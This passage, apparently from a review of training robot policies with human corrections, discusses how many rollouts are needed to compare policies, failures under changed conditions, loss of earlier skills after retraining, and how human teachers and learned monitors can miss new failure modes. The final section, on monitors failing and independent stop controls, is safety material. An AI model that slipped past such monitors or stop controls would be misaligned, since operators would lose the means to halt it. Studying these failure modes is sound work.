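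Comparing two reliable policies can take hundreds of rollouts. Suppose another round of corrections raises the true success rate from 96% to 99%, which cuts failures by three quarters. A team would need about 420 rollouts with each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting this improvement at the usual 5% significance level. With 25 rollouts each, the typical result would be 24 successes for the old policy and 25 for the new one.

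These calculations also assume that each rollout is independent and that the test resembles the robot's later work. If the team keeps starting the mug in the same five positions, 300 successes are much weaker evidence of reliability than the table suggests. A long series of tests in one laboratory cannot rule out frequent failures in someone's kitchen.

### Beyond the corrected conditions

Vision-language-action models can fail much more often when conditions change. In *RESCUE*, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 failed in 3 of 300 rollouts under standard conditions and in 121 of 962, or about 13%, under altered conditions. The study did not compare models trained with and without human corrections, so it cannot show whether corrections would have reduced this gap.

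Corrections cover the mistakes that a particular policy made in the places where the teacher watched it. In the HACTS test with moved objects, the teacher had recorded takeovers in the new positions, so the test does not show that corrections help elsewhere. There is less reason to expect that correcting a mug's tilt in daylight will help the robot find the handle in the dark. General habits may carry over better, since a policy that has learned to back up and try again, as in RaC, could do so after mistakes that nobody corrected.

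A fair test would start with one policy, train one version with corrections and another with an equal amount of extra demonstrations, and compare them under conditions that neither had seen. Testing both under the original conditions as well could separate a general improvement from greater robustness to changed conditions.

### Keeping earlier skills

Training on new corrections can also make the policy worse at tasks it already does well. Suppose a robot can perform ten tasks and the teacher corrects only the mug task. If the engineer continues training on those corrections alone, the policy may lose the other nine skills because the data contains no examples of them. HG-DAgger reduces this risk by retraining on all the earlier data along with the corrections. But if half of the training weight goes to corrections, as in Sirius, the other nine tasks still get a smaller share than before.

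CR-DAgger offers another kind of protection, because an engineer could switch off its learned correction for the other tasks and use the original policy.

Sirius-Fleet improved a single policy for ten real-world tasks, and the researchers collected 100 new rollouts for every task in every round. Because every task kept receiving new data, the experiment did not test whether the policy retains a skill once new data for it stops. An average across tasks can also rise while performance on one of them falls.

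Retraining on corrections can worsen performance even on the corrected task, as it did for almond scooping after some of the novices' corrections in the BlenDAgger study. A team should therefore keep the old policy until the new one has passed tests on both old and new tasks. Gao and colleagues similarly treat validation as a separate step before a retrained model is deployed. An 80% chance of detecting a drop in success from 95% to 85% on an old task requires about 140 rollouts of each policy. Testing ten tasks this way would take 2,800 rollouts, or about 31 hours of robot time at 40 seconds per rollout.

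Retraining can affect human oversight too. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* points out that a safety driver's chance of intervening successfully depends on the kinds of failure the system produces, which change as the system develops. A teacher who has learned to watch for crooked grips may be slow to notice when a new policy grips well but releases the mug too early. A monitor trained on takeovers from the old policy can have the same weakness.

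For this reason, an operator should be able to stop the robot without relying on an alarm. California's rules for testing self-driving cars require the test driver to watch the road, the vehicle and the driving system, and to be ready to take over immediately. The equivalent for a robot arm is a stop control that works whatever the policy or the monitor is doing, with someone close enough to use it.
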